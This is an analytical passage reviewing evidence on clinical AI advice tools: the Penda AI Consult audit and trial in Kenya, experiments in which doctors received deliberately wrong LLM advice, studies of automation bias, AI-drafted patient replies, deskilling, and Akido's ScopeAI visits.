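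If clinicians had accepted all the advice without reading it critically, harmful advice would have reached the notes in 115 visits instead of 67, and helpful advice would have reduced a risk in 480 instead of 118. By this count, clinicians' review kept out 48 harmful recommendations but also 362 helpful ones. These counts don't justify dropping the review, because the 48 may include some of the most dangerous advice. In one case, a clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. Still, the audit gives little evidence that a clinician's review reliably separates good advice from bad.

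Sivanathan and colleagues cite the audit as a warning, arguing that good average performance hid the less common harms and that clinicians did not reliably catch the failures. They are right about the clinicians, who let through more than half of the harmful advice. But they leave out the 118 visits in which the tool reduced a risk, and they call the audit prospective although the reviewers examined old records. They mainly criticize AI that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement, which Penda has not tried.

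### The randomised trial

The trial tested the newer version of AI Consult, which checks notes in the background, and measured patient outcomes. It ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in all 16 Penda clinics. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and each patient belonged to the group of the clinician who saw them. This design is called a cluster-randomised trial, with each clinician's patients forming a cluster. If patients had been assigned individually, clinicians could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients they saw without it.

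The main analysis included 9,347 of the trial's 9,691 patients. Research assistants, who did not know which group a patient was in, telephoned on days 3 and 14. They lost touch with 90 patients, a far smaller share than in the 2025 study.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided when the two could not agree.

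Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

### How the adjustment reversed the result

Patients seen with the tool did slightly worse before adjustment (odds ratio about 1.08) but seem to have done better after it. Both calculations can be correct because patients seen with and without the tool were unevenly spread across the clinics.

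The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the non-AI group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. With 103 clinicians randomised across 16 clinics, there are about six per clinic, so one or two busy clinicians can put most of a clinic's patients in one group. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to return, a simple comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic.

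An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,500 (2.7%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's main analysis accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so its result is a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw percentages. Also accounting for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience moved the odds ratio a little further in the tool's favour, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

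The individual estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and clinics with only a few failures are likely to end up close to it.

News coverage can give opposite impressions depending on which figure it uses. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, which were 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Someone who read only one of these articles would not guess that the other figure points the opposite way.

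### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or 91.8% combined. It rated 40 neutral and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 it considered clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Counts in a flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues show where those judgements fell:

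| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

In more than two-thirds of the unjustified responses, the clinician did some of what the alert recommended. An alert can contain several suggestions, such as repeating a temperature, examining the ears and changing a drug, and a clinician with patients waiting may pick the quickest. Following part of an alert is a much milder fault than dismissing it unread, though the clinician may have skipped the important suggestion.

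The panel rated outright refusals worst and thought only 18 of the 232 were justified. This is harsher than the 2025 study suggested, but the panel judged from the written record. A clinician may have skipped a test because the patient could not pay for it, without recording the reason. Doctors who have already rated nearly all the advice as safe will also tend to see any departure from it as a mistake.

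Clinicians at Penda under-used the AI's advice far more often than they over-relied on it (automation bias). In these alerts, they rejected advice without good reason 214 times and followed it fully without good reason 15 times. In the audit, they kept a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362 visits, and harmful advice reached the notes in 67. The harmful advice that clinicians followed may still have mattered more per case.

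But over-reliance is easiest to see when the tool shows a red alert. The panel did not review visits in which the tool showed a green tick and missed something, so the 1,000 alerts provide no evidence about errors of omission.

The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, several times longer than in the rural Punjab health centres, yet clinicians completely followed fewer than one red alert in five. Visits with the tool may have been up to a minute longer, a smaller difference than in the 2025 study. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or the tool may have slowed them less when Penda was not pressing them to clear alerts. Agweyu and colleagues introduced no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial.

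### Better notes and cheaper antibiotics

The panel rated 2,000 visits on whether the notes were complete and whether the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. The AI group did better on all three, with adjusted odds ratios of about 1.7 for a higher rating. Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence that the tool improved documentation and care.

This study is stronger evidence about documentation than about care. The software let clinicians copy GPT-4o's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may be GPT-4o's own words. A copied treatment plan counts as better care only if the clinician carried it out. Ratings of notes were already a weak point of the 2025 study, and they are weaker evidence here because the software could supply the text as well as prompt clinicians to write it.

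Specific decisions, which are harder to make look better through improved notes alone, changed little. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The panel judged antibiotic use correct for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. This comparison included only 315 patients, and the confidence interval for correct use (0.48 to 1.55) is compatible with a large effect in either direction. There was also no clear difference in the prescribing of malaria drugs or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

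Diabetes was an exception, as clinicians identified fewer eligible patients as being at risk with AI Consult (50%) than without it (54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes, but they did not test this. A bigger problem in both groups was that only about one in twenty patients at risk had a diabetes test.

Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the saving was 15 cents, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 cents. The University of Birmingham attributes the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing, but the paper gives cheaper drugs only as one possible explanation, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Running GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building, integrating and supporting the software.

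Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups, and 95% of those who answered the survey thought the consultation had been the right length.

### What the trial was too small to detect

Agweyu and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that AI Consult would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. With about 9,000 patients, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Few interventions in primary care achieve as much, and a checker that gives advice was unlikely to, because clinicians often disregard the advice.

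The trial was inconclusive mainly because it assumed the tool would halve the failure rate. Smaller effects need far larger trials, because the number of patients required rises roughly with the square of the precision. By the usual formula, with the trial's other assumptions unchanged, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take around 40,000 patients. The trial paper attributes the result partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, matching the expected 2%.

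A smaller benefit therefore remains possible. The best estimate is five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions in primary care get better on their own, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may hardly change outcomes.

The design may also have hidden some of the effect. As in the 2025 study, clinicians without the tool could learn from colleagues who had it. The trial started four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians without the tool may recently have spent weeks using it. If they retained what they learned from it, the comparison group was better than a group that had never used the tool.

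Deaths and hospital admissions are even harder to study. There were 33 during the trial, six of them deaths. In the main analysis, they affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94. That interval is consistent with anything from a 70% fall in the odds of a serious event to a near doubling.

After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how large a trial would have to be to study serious events. They concluded that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Mateen gave WEMU a figure of about 139,000.

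### What "no safety signal" means

The trial team watched for harm more closely than Penda had through its staff reports. In follow-up calls, research assistants from outside Penda asked about problems. A study physician reviewed each suspected case before the expert panel judged whether the tool had contributed. The team had 48 hours to report each serious event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board. The board made an early check after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so much of this protection came from the trial's rules and would not automatically continue in routine use.

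The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the tool "was safe", but they warn in the discussion that finding no difference does not show equal safety. A trial designed to prove safety sets the largest acceptable increase in harm in advance and then tests whether the data rule it out, but this trial set no such limit.

When an event has not occurred in n patients, the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in n. If AI Consult caused no serious harm among the 4,693 patients in its group, it could still cause such harm in up to about one in 1,600 visits. Penda's clinics receive more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate it would seriously harm four or five patients a week. There is no evidence that the true rate is anywhere near that high, but the trial cannot rule it out.

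The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would recognise harm from the tool. This would be fairly easy if a clinician followed a dangerous recommendation, but much harder if a green tick led the clinician not to take another look, because the record would show an ordinary missed diagnosis. And the trial left out patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival, for whom a mistake is most likely to be fatal.

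### Results for one version of the model

Some readers see the trial as a plain negative result. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, argues that capable AI does not amount to clinical benefit, and that researchers should investigate negative results instead of dismissing them. Before the results appeared, Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* had warned against premature celebration of the 2025 findings. The trial supports that warning, since it confirmed that notes look better with the tool but did not show that patients do better. Mateen himself called the result "reassuring but also sobering". However, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, so it does not establish that AI Consult has none.

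Agweyu and colleagues reply that their results apply to one version of one model, GPT-4o as released in May 2025, and that newer versions will probably reason better. They call the trial a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Their point is fair, and the audit has the same limitation, as it tested GPT-4o without adding Kenyan guidelines.

A better model may still not change much at Penda. The panel already considered nearly 92% of the advice in red alerts safe, and clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of it. A newer model could give fewer harmful recommendations and miss fewer problems, but it would not by itself give a clinician time to re-examine a child. If the disappointing result on treatment failure no longer applies to a new model, neither does the reassuring result on serious events, so Penda would have to check for harm again after each change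 of model.

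## Experiments in which doctors received wrong AI advice

Reviewers in Nairobi had to decide after the visit whether the software's advice had been right, and they could not see what the clinician would have done with different advice. Experimenters can avoid both problems by choosing cases with a known answer and deliberately giving some doctors wrong advice, which no ethics committee would allow with real patients.

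The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

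Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap exists because the right ones helped radiologists.

### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a similar test that researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran with an LLM in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases).

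For each vignette, doctors could see a recommendation from GPT-4o, use ordinary reference sources, or both. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, describes these errors as clinically significant. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls them hallucinations.

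Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, so a doctor could lose marks for weak reasoning as well as for a wrong diagnosis.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
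| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with altered advice must have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the other group's average. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

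The researchers conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who spotted and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have lacked the help that a doctor in the other group received on the same case. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from following bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate the two.

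The experiment also cannot show whether the training worked, because every doctor received it. It does show that doctors remained susceptible to errors of commission after 20 hours of training that included practice in judging AI output.

### How much the same tool helped

The same group had also tested whether doctors do better with an LLM than without one. The Lahore university (LUMS) reports that the trial included 58 doctors, all with the same amount of training. Those using GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources. The benefit was far larger than in the American experiment described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where access to GPT-4 barely raised doctors' scores.

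Training may explain some of the contrast, since the American doctors had no comparable course. But the Lahore doctors also had much more room to improve. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, argues that training in critical evaluation is essential for safe use of AI. He may be right, but neither Lahore trial tested this by comparing trained doctors with untrained ones.

Doctors with wrong advice scored perhaps 62% in one trial, and doctors with no AI scored 43% in the other. This difference does not establish that bad advice is better than none, because the doctors were different and the cases and marking may have been too. A trial with three groups, one with good advice, one with partly wrong advice and one with no AI, would measure how much damage wrong advice does.

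GPT-4o alone also outscored the doctors who used it in the benefit trial, but doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed. A doctor's review is most valuable in such cases, and a clinic that told doctors to accept the model's answer would lose that benefit.

### Half of the advice was wrong

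Errors are much more common in these experiments than they should be in a clinic. The Lahore researchers altered half the recommendations in the group that received errors, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. In the Nairobi audit, reviewers found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of replies. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 23 points on the cases where it occurs, the average falls by about 11.5 points when half the advice is wrong, but by less than two points at the Nairobi rate.

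Experiments with many planted errors probably overstate the total harm from wrong AI advice, but they may understate how readily doctors accept any one wrong recommendation. A doctor who sees an obvious error in every second vignette has more reason to check the next recommendation than one who has just seen a dozen sound ones in a row.

Doctors in the trial also had an average of 12.5 minutes for each vignette, four to six times as long as a visit in the rural health centres of Punjab, the province whose capital is Lahore. They did not have to question or examine a patient or explain a treatment in that time. However, a doctor in a clinic who doubts a recommendation can go back to the patient with more questions, which is not possible with a vignette.

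### An accuracy reminder and a traffic light

In 2026, the Lahore group tested a way of helping doctors decide when to trust the AI (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They randomly assigned 72 doctors to two groups and gave them all six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. This time, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors for both groups. Doctors needed at least ten hours of training with an LLM to take part, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the registry entry, which has the same title as the paper.

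One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. This rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families, shown as a number with a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

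That is a real improvement, though the interval includes quite small effects. The published abstract gives a single score for all six vignettes, not separate scores for right and wrong advice. Doctors most likely accepted less of the wrong advice, but the abstract does not establish this or show whether they also accepted less of the right advice.

The difference matters because most advice in a clinic should be right. The effect of the signals on the average score depends on how often the advice is wrong:

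change in average score = e × g − (1 − e) × l

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, g is the number of points doctors gain on those cases because of the signals, and l is the number they lose on the cases with right advice. In the trial, e was 0.5 and the change was 7.6 points, so g was about 15.2 points larger than l. Several combinations fit this result, and they lead to very different outcomes if only 8% of the advice is wrong, roughly as in the Nairobi audit:

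| Invented scenario | Gain when advice is wrong (g) | Loss when advice is right (l) | Change if half is wrong | Change if 8% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals make doctors suspicious of everything | 20.2 | 5.0 | +7.6 | −3.0 |
| Signals affect only wrong advice | 15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.2 |
| Signals also make doctors accept more right advice | 10.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | +5.4 |

The trial's main result would be the same in all three. In Nairobi, clinicians ignored much more good advice than bad, so signals that made them more suspicious could do more harm than good there.

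Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the other LLMs to catch. A human inserted them into answers that the model would otherwise have got right, so three capable models are likely to flag them. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because LLMs trained on similar text can share the same gaps. All three might then rate a mistake as correct, and the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. A useful next trial would test the signals on the model's own mistakes and report results for right and wrong advice separately.

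The trial also combined the general reminder with the traffic-light signals for individual cases, so it cannot show which of them helped. A reminder of ChatGPT's high accuracy might even encourage doctors to check less. The traffic light points to particular cases, which is more useful to a doctor who has time to check only a few.

### Citations that make wrong advice more convincing

Another possible remedy is to show doctors the sources of the advice so that they can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. They planted no errors, so the wrong answers were the system's own.

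Forty-six doctors from 21 countries who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer and its citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

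Doctors relied on the system very differently depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer:

| | Supporting citation | No supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the citations seemed irrelevant, doctors almost always kept their correct answers. When a citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Asking doctors to check the sources therefore offers little protection against a wrong answer with a plausible source. A doctor with only half a minute will find it even harder to notice that the source does not fit the patient.

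These numbers do not prove that citations changed anyone's mind. Every doctor saw citations, and the researchers grouped the decisions by what the doctors thought of the citations. A doctor already leaning toward the system's answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The groups with wrong advice are also small. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to show them to only some doctors.

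Overall, doctors corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right answer they abandoned. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong, the doctor followed the system 17 times (35%). The study's doctors were specialists answering questions in their own field, with no clinic workload. Few clinicians in short consultations are specialists of this kind, and a clinical officer with a queue of patients might well follow more of the wrong answers.

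Other forms of explanation have similar problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that LLM-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the proposed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

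An explanation of the AI's advice gives a doctor something to check, but it also makes the advice more persuasive. The explanation is most useful when it points to a fact the doctor can verify quickly, such as a laboratory result or a dose limit. A fluent paragraph of reasoning takes longer to check and is easier to accept.

### Ten seconds per slide

Few experiments put doctors under time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues in Germany did so in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). They asked 28 experts in pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. If the estimate is too high, the test may wrongly come back negative and lead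 to the wrong treatment.

The experts estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI, then did the same images again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but the experts could still answer late. The AI's estimates came from a working model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

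Three papers describe this experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) states that it extends the earlier analysis, and it uses the same 28 experts and 560 AI-assisted estimates. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of bias with the same participants, images and procedure.

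The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
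| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct estimates abandoned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those abandoned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger. The eight-point difference in average size could easily be chance, because each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely.

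The 7% rate is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When the AI was wrong and the experts had been right themselves, they must have accepted its advice more than 7% of the time. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and experts may have changed their estimates over two weeks for unrelated reasons, so some of the 38 might have crossed the 25% line anyway.

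There is better evidence that the countdown made experts lean more on the AI. The researchers treated each final estimate as roughly a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × expert's own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight w of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its figure. The AI's weight was about 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A separate measure of reliance, on a similar scale, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant difference.

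The formula suggests why errors might grow larger without becoming more common. If an expert's own estimate is 20%, which is correct, and the AI's is 40%, the expert's final estimate is about 28% with a weight of 0.41 and nearly 30% with a weight of 0.48. Both are on the wrong side of the 25% line, so greater reliance on the AI makes the error larger but does not add another one.

On average, the AI helped the experts under time pressure. Their average error was 12.2 points with the AI and the countdown, compared with 13.6 points alone with no countdown. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, reasonably warned in a 2026 commentary about systems that perform well in calm conditions and worse in busy ones. A busy laboratory could make fewer errors overall with this tool and still make some that it would not have made without it.

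More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as in the mammography study. Experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they were in an AI-assisted estimate, the more they had relied on the AI. A clinic therefore cannot use a doctor's confidence to judge whether the doctor has checked the AI's output.

The experiment also casts doubt on the common advice that doctors should form their own opinion before looking at the AI's. This works if the software and the doctor make different mistakes. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases where the expert and the AI both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. In those cases, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own had 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Agreement with the AI seems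 to have reassured experts that their wrong estimates were correct.

Time pressure appeared to weaken this pattern, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall. The analysis included only estimates that turned out to be wrong, and it used different rules to select the close and distant ones, so the exact weights are somewhat uncertain. But the problem would be familiar in a clinic, where a doctor who has written down the wrong diagnosis has little reason to reconsider it when the software agrees.

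A countdown doesn't reproduce the time pressure of a busy day well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one, and that the images came without clinical background. The experts also had no worried parent in the room and reviewed only 20 images per round. An experiment closer to a rural clinic would have doctors see dozens of simulated patients in one session, with the AI wrong about a few of those seen late in the day.

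### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors can miss errors in an AI's text even when reviewing it is their only task. Many health systems let patients write to their doctor through a website, and some now use an LLM to draft the reply, which the doctor reads, edits if necessary, and sends. Biro and colleagues simulated this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor handled 18 messages and their drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors.

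Doctors sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts without changing a word, according to a summary by epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with an error. These figures suggest that roughly four to eight doctors edited a draft but left the error in. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of review would therefore overestimate how often doctors check the content.

Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental effort, but most of the doctors missed errors in them. The sample was small, the doctors knew that nobody would receive the messages, and they did not have the patient history that a doctor may know from years of visits. In practice, doctors might be more careful, or they might answer between appointments and read even faster.

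*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that overall use of AI-drafted replies to patients was 19.4%. The AI tool also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to read. The low use may mean that professionals rejected poor drafts or that they ignored the feature. The usage rate does not measure how well they checked the drafts they sent.

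Proper checking may also remove the time saving. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with real replies. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing their own reply. A doctor who is short of time can avoid the editing by discarding the draft or sending it unread. Only discarding it is safe, but the software's interface usually makes sending it unread just as easy.

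### Whether doctors keep the skill to disagree

Doctors can override bad advice only if they can recognise it, and working with AI for months may weaken that ability. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

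Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found one in 22.4% (145 of 648) when working without it, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The Polish result suggests that a clinic should not assume that, when the internet connection fails, its staff will be as skilled as they were before they began using AI. In the formula for net change in harmful errors, a loss of skill raises r, clinicians' own error rate.

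The study was observational, however, and the doctors' skill may not be the only thing that changed. In the later period the centres also did 734 colonoscopies with AI, so their total workload rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or rushed doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier ones, although the result held after adjustment for some differences. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing.

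The Pathologist says that researchers have documented loss of skill in radiology, pathology and colonoscopy, and calls the findings convergent. The findings may be convergent, but spotting a growth on a moving image is a narrow visual task. Clinical officers also have to decide what to ask patients, and the colonoscopy study cannot show whether an LLM that suggests diagnoses would weaken their skill at this in the same way.

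Seeing the software's mistakes does not necessarily correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either very sensitive or barely sensitive to a medicine. The labels were wrong, because all of the patients were equally sensitive. The doctors saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to discover the error, but they struggled to do so.

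That was a favourable setting for learning, since the doctors got feedback on every patient. After a short consultation, a doctor may never find out that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient may get better anyway, go to another clinic, or come back to a different doctor. Clinics could provide some of this feedback by following up a sample of patients and telling the doctor when both the doctor and the software had been wrong.

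## Visits run by medical assistants and signed off later by a doctor

At Akido, an American healthcare company, the doctor who approves a diagnosis may never have met the patient. The company's software, ScopeAI, guides a medical assistant or outreach worker through the visit and drafts a diagnosis and plan for a doctor to approve later. Akido has about 100 clinics in California, New York and Rhode Island, and also runs street medicine teams, which treat homeless people in camps and shelters.

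### How a ScopeAI visit works

The clearest description of these visits is in LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, a republished January 2026 article from the news site CalMatters. An outreach worker sits with the patient, holding a tablet or laptop. ScopeAI records and transcribes the conversation and keeps suggesting new questions based on the patient's answers. Once it has enough information, it suggests diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reviews these remotely, usually on the same day, and approves them, changes them or, in a complex case, arranges to see the patient.

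Akido demonstrated ScopeAI with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. After several follow-up questions, the software suggested a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or chronic bronchitis, along with a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*, the doctor also gets a log of the software's reasons.

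LAist reports that outreach workers without medical training conduct the visits, while Fierce Healthcare reports that trained medical assistants and community health workers do. The difference matters because a trained assistant is more likely to notice swollen ankles or laboured breathing that the software's questions do not cover.

The doctor must approve a prescription before the patient gets the medicine, so the doctor can still catch a mistake. Asking the patient another question is harder, because someone who lives in a tent may have moved by the time the doctor reads the draft.

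Some of Akido's doctors do meet their patients. In a July announcement, Akido (2026) describes ScopeAI listening during a doctor's own appointments and quotes Jocelyn Dee, a street medicine physician who uses it in Los Angeles camps. It is unclear how many visits a doctor attends and how many an assistant handles alone.

### How much one doctor approves

Before Akido introduced the AI, each of its street medicine doctors in Los Angeles and Kern counties could look after about 200 patients at a time. Karthik Murali, the company's head of safety net programs, told LAist that the number is now closer to 350. He attributes the increase to doctors spending less time on routine questions and paperwork. If doctors work the same hours as before, each patient gets 43% less of a doctor's time.

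A doctor's caseload doesn't show how many visits they review, because one patient may need care every week and another twice a year. Neither LAist nor Fierce Healthcare reports how many visits a doctor signs off in a day, how many minutes each review takes, or how often doctors change the draft. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how carefully the company's doctors review the drafts.

Even knowing how often doctors changed drafts would be hard to interpret alone. If they changed 3% of drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the doctors might be skimming them. Akido could find out which by having a second doctor examine a random sample of patients in person, without seeing the draft, and then comparing the two plans.

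### What the company's figures measure

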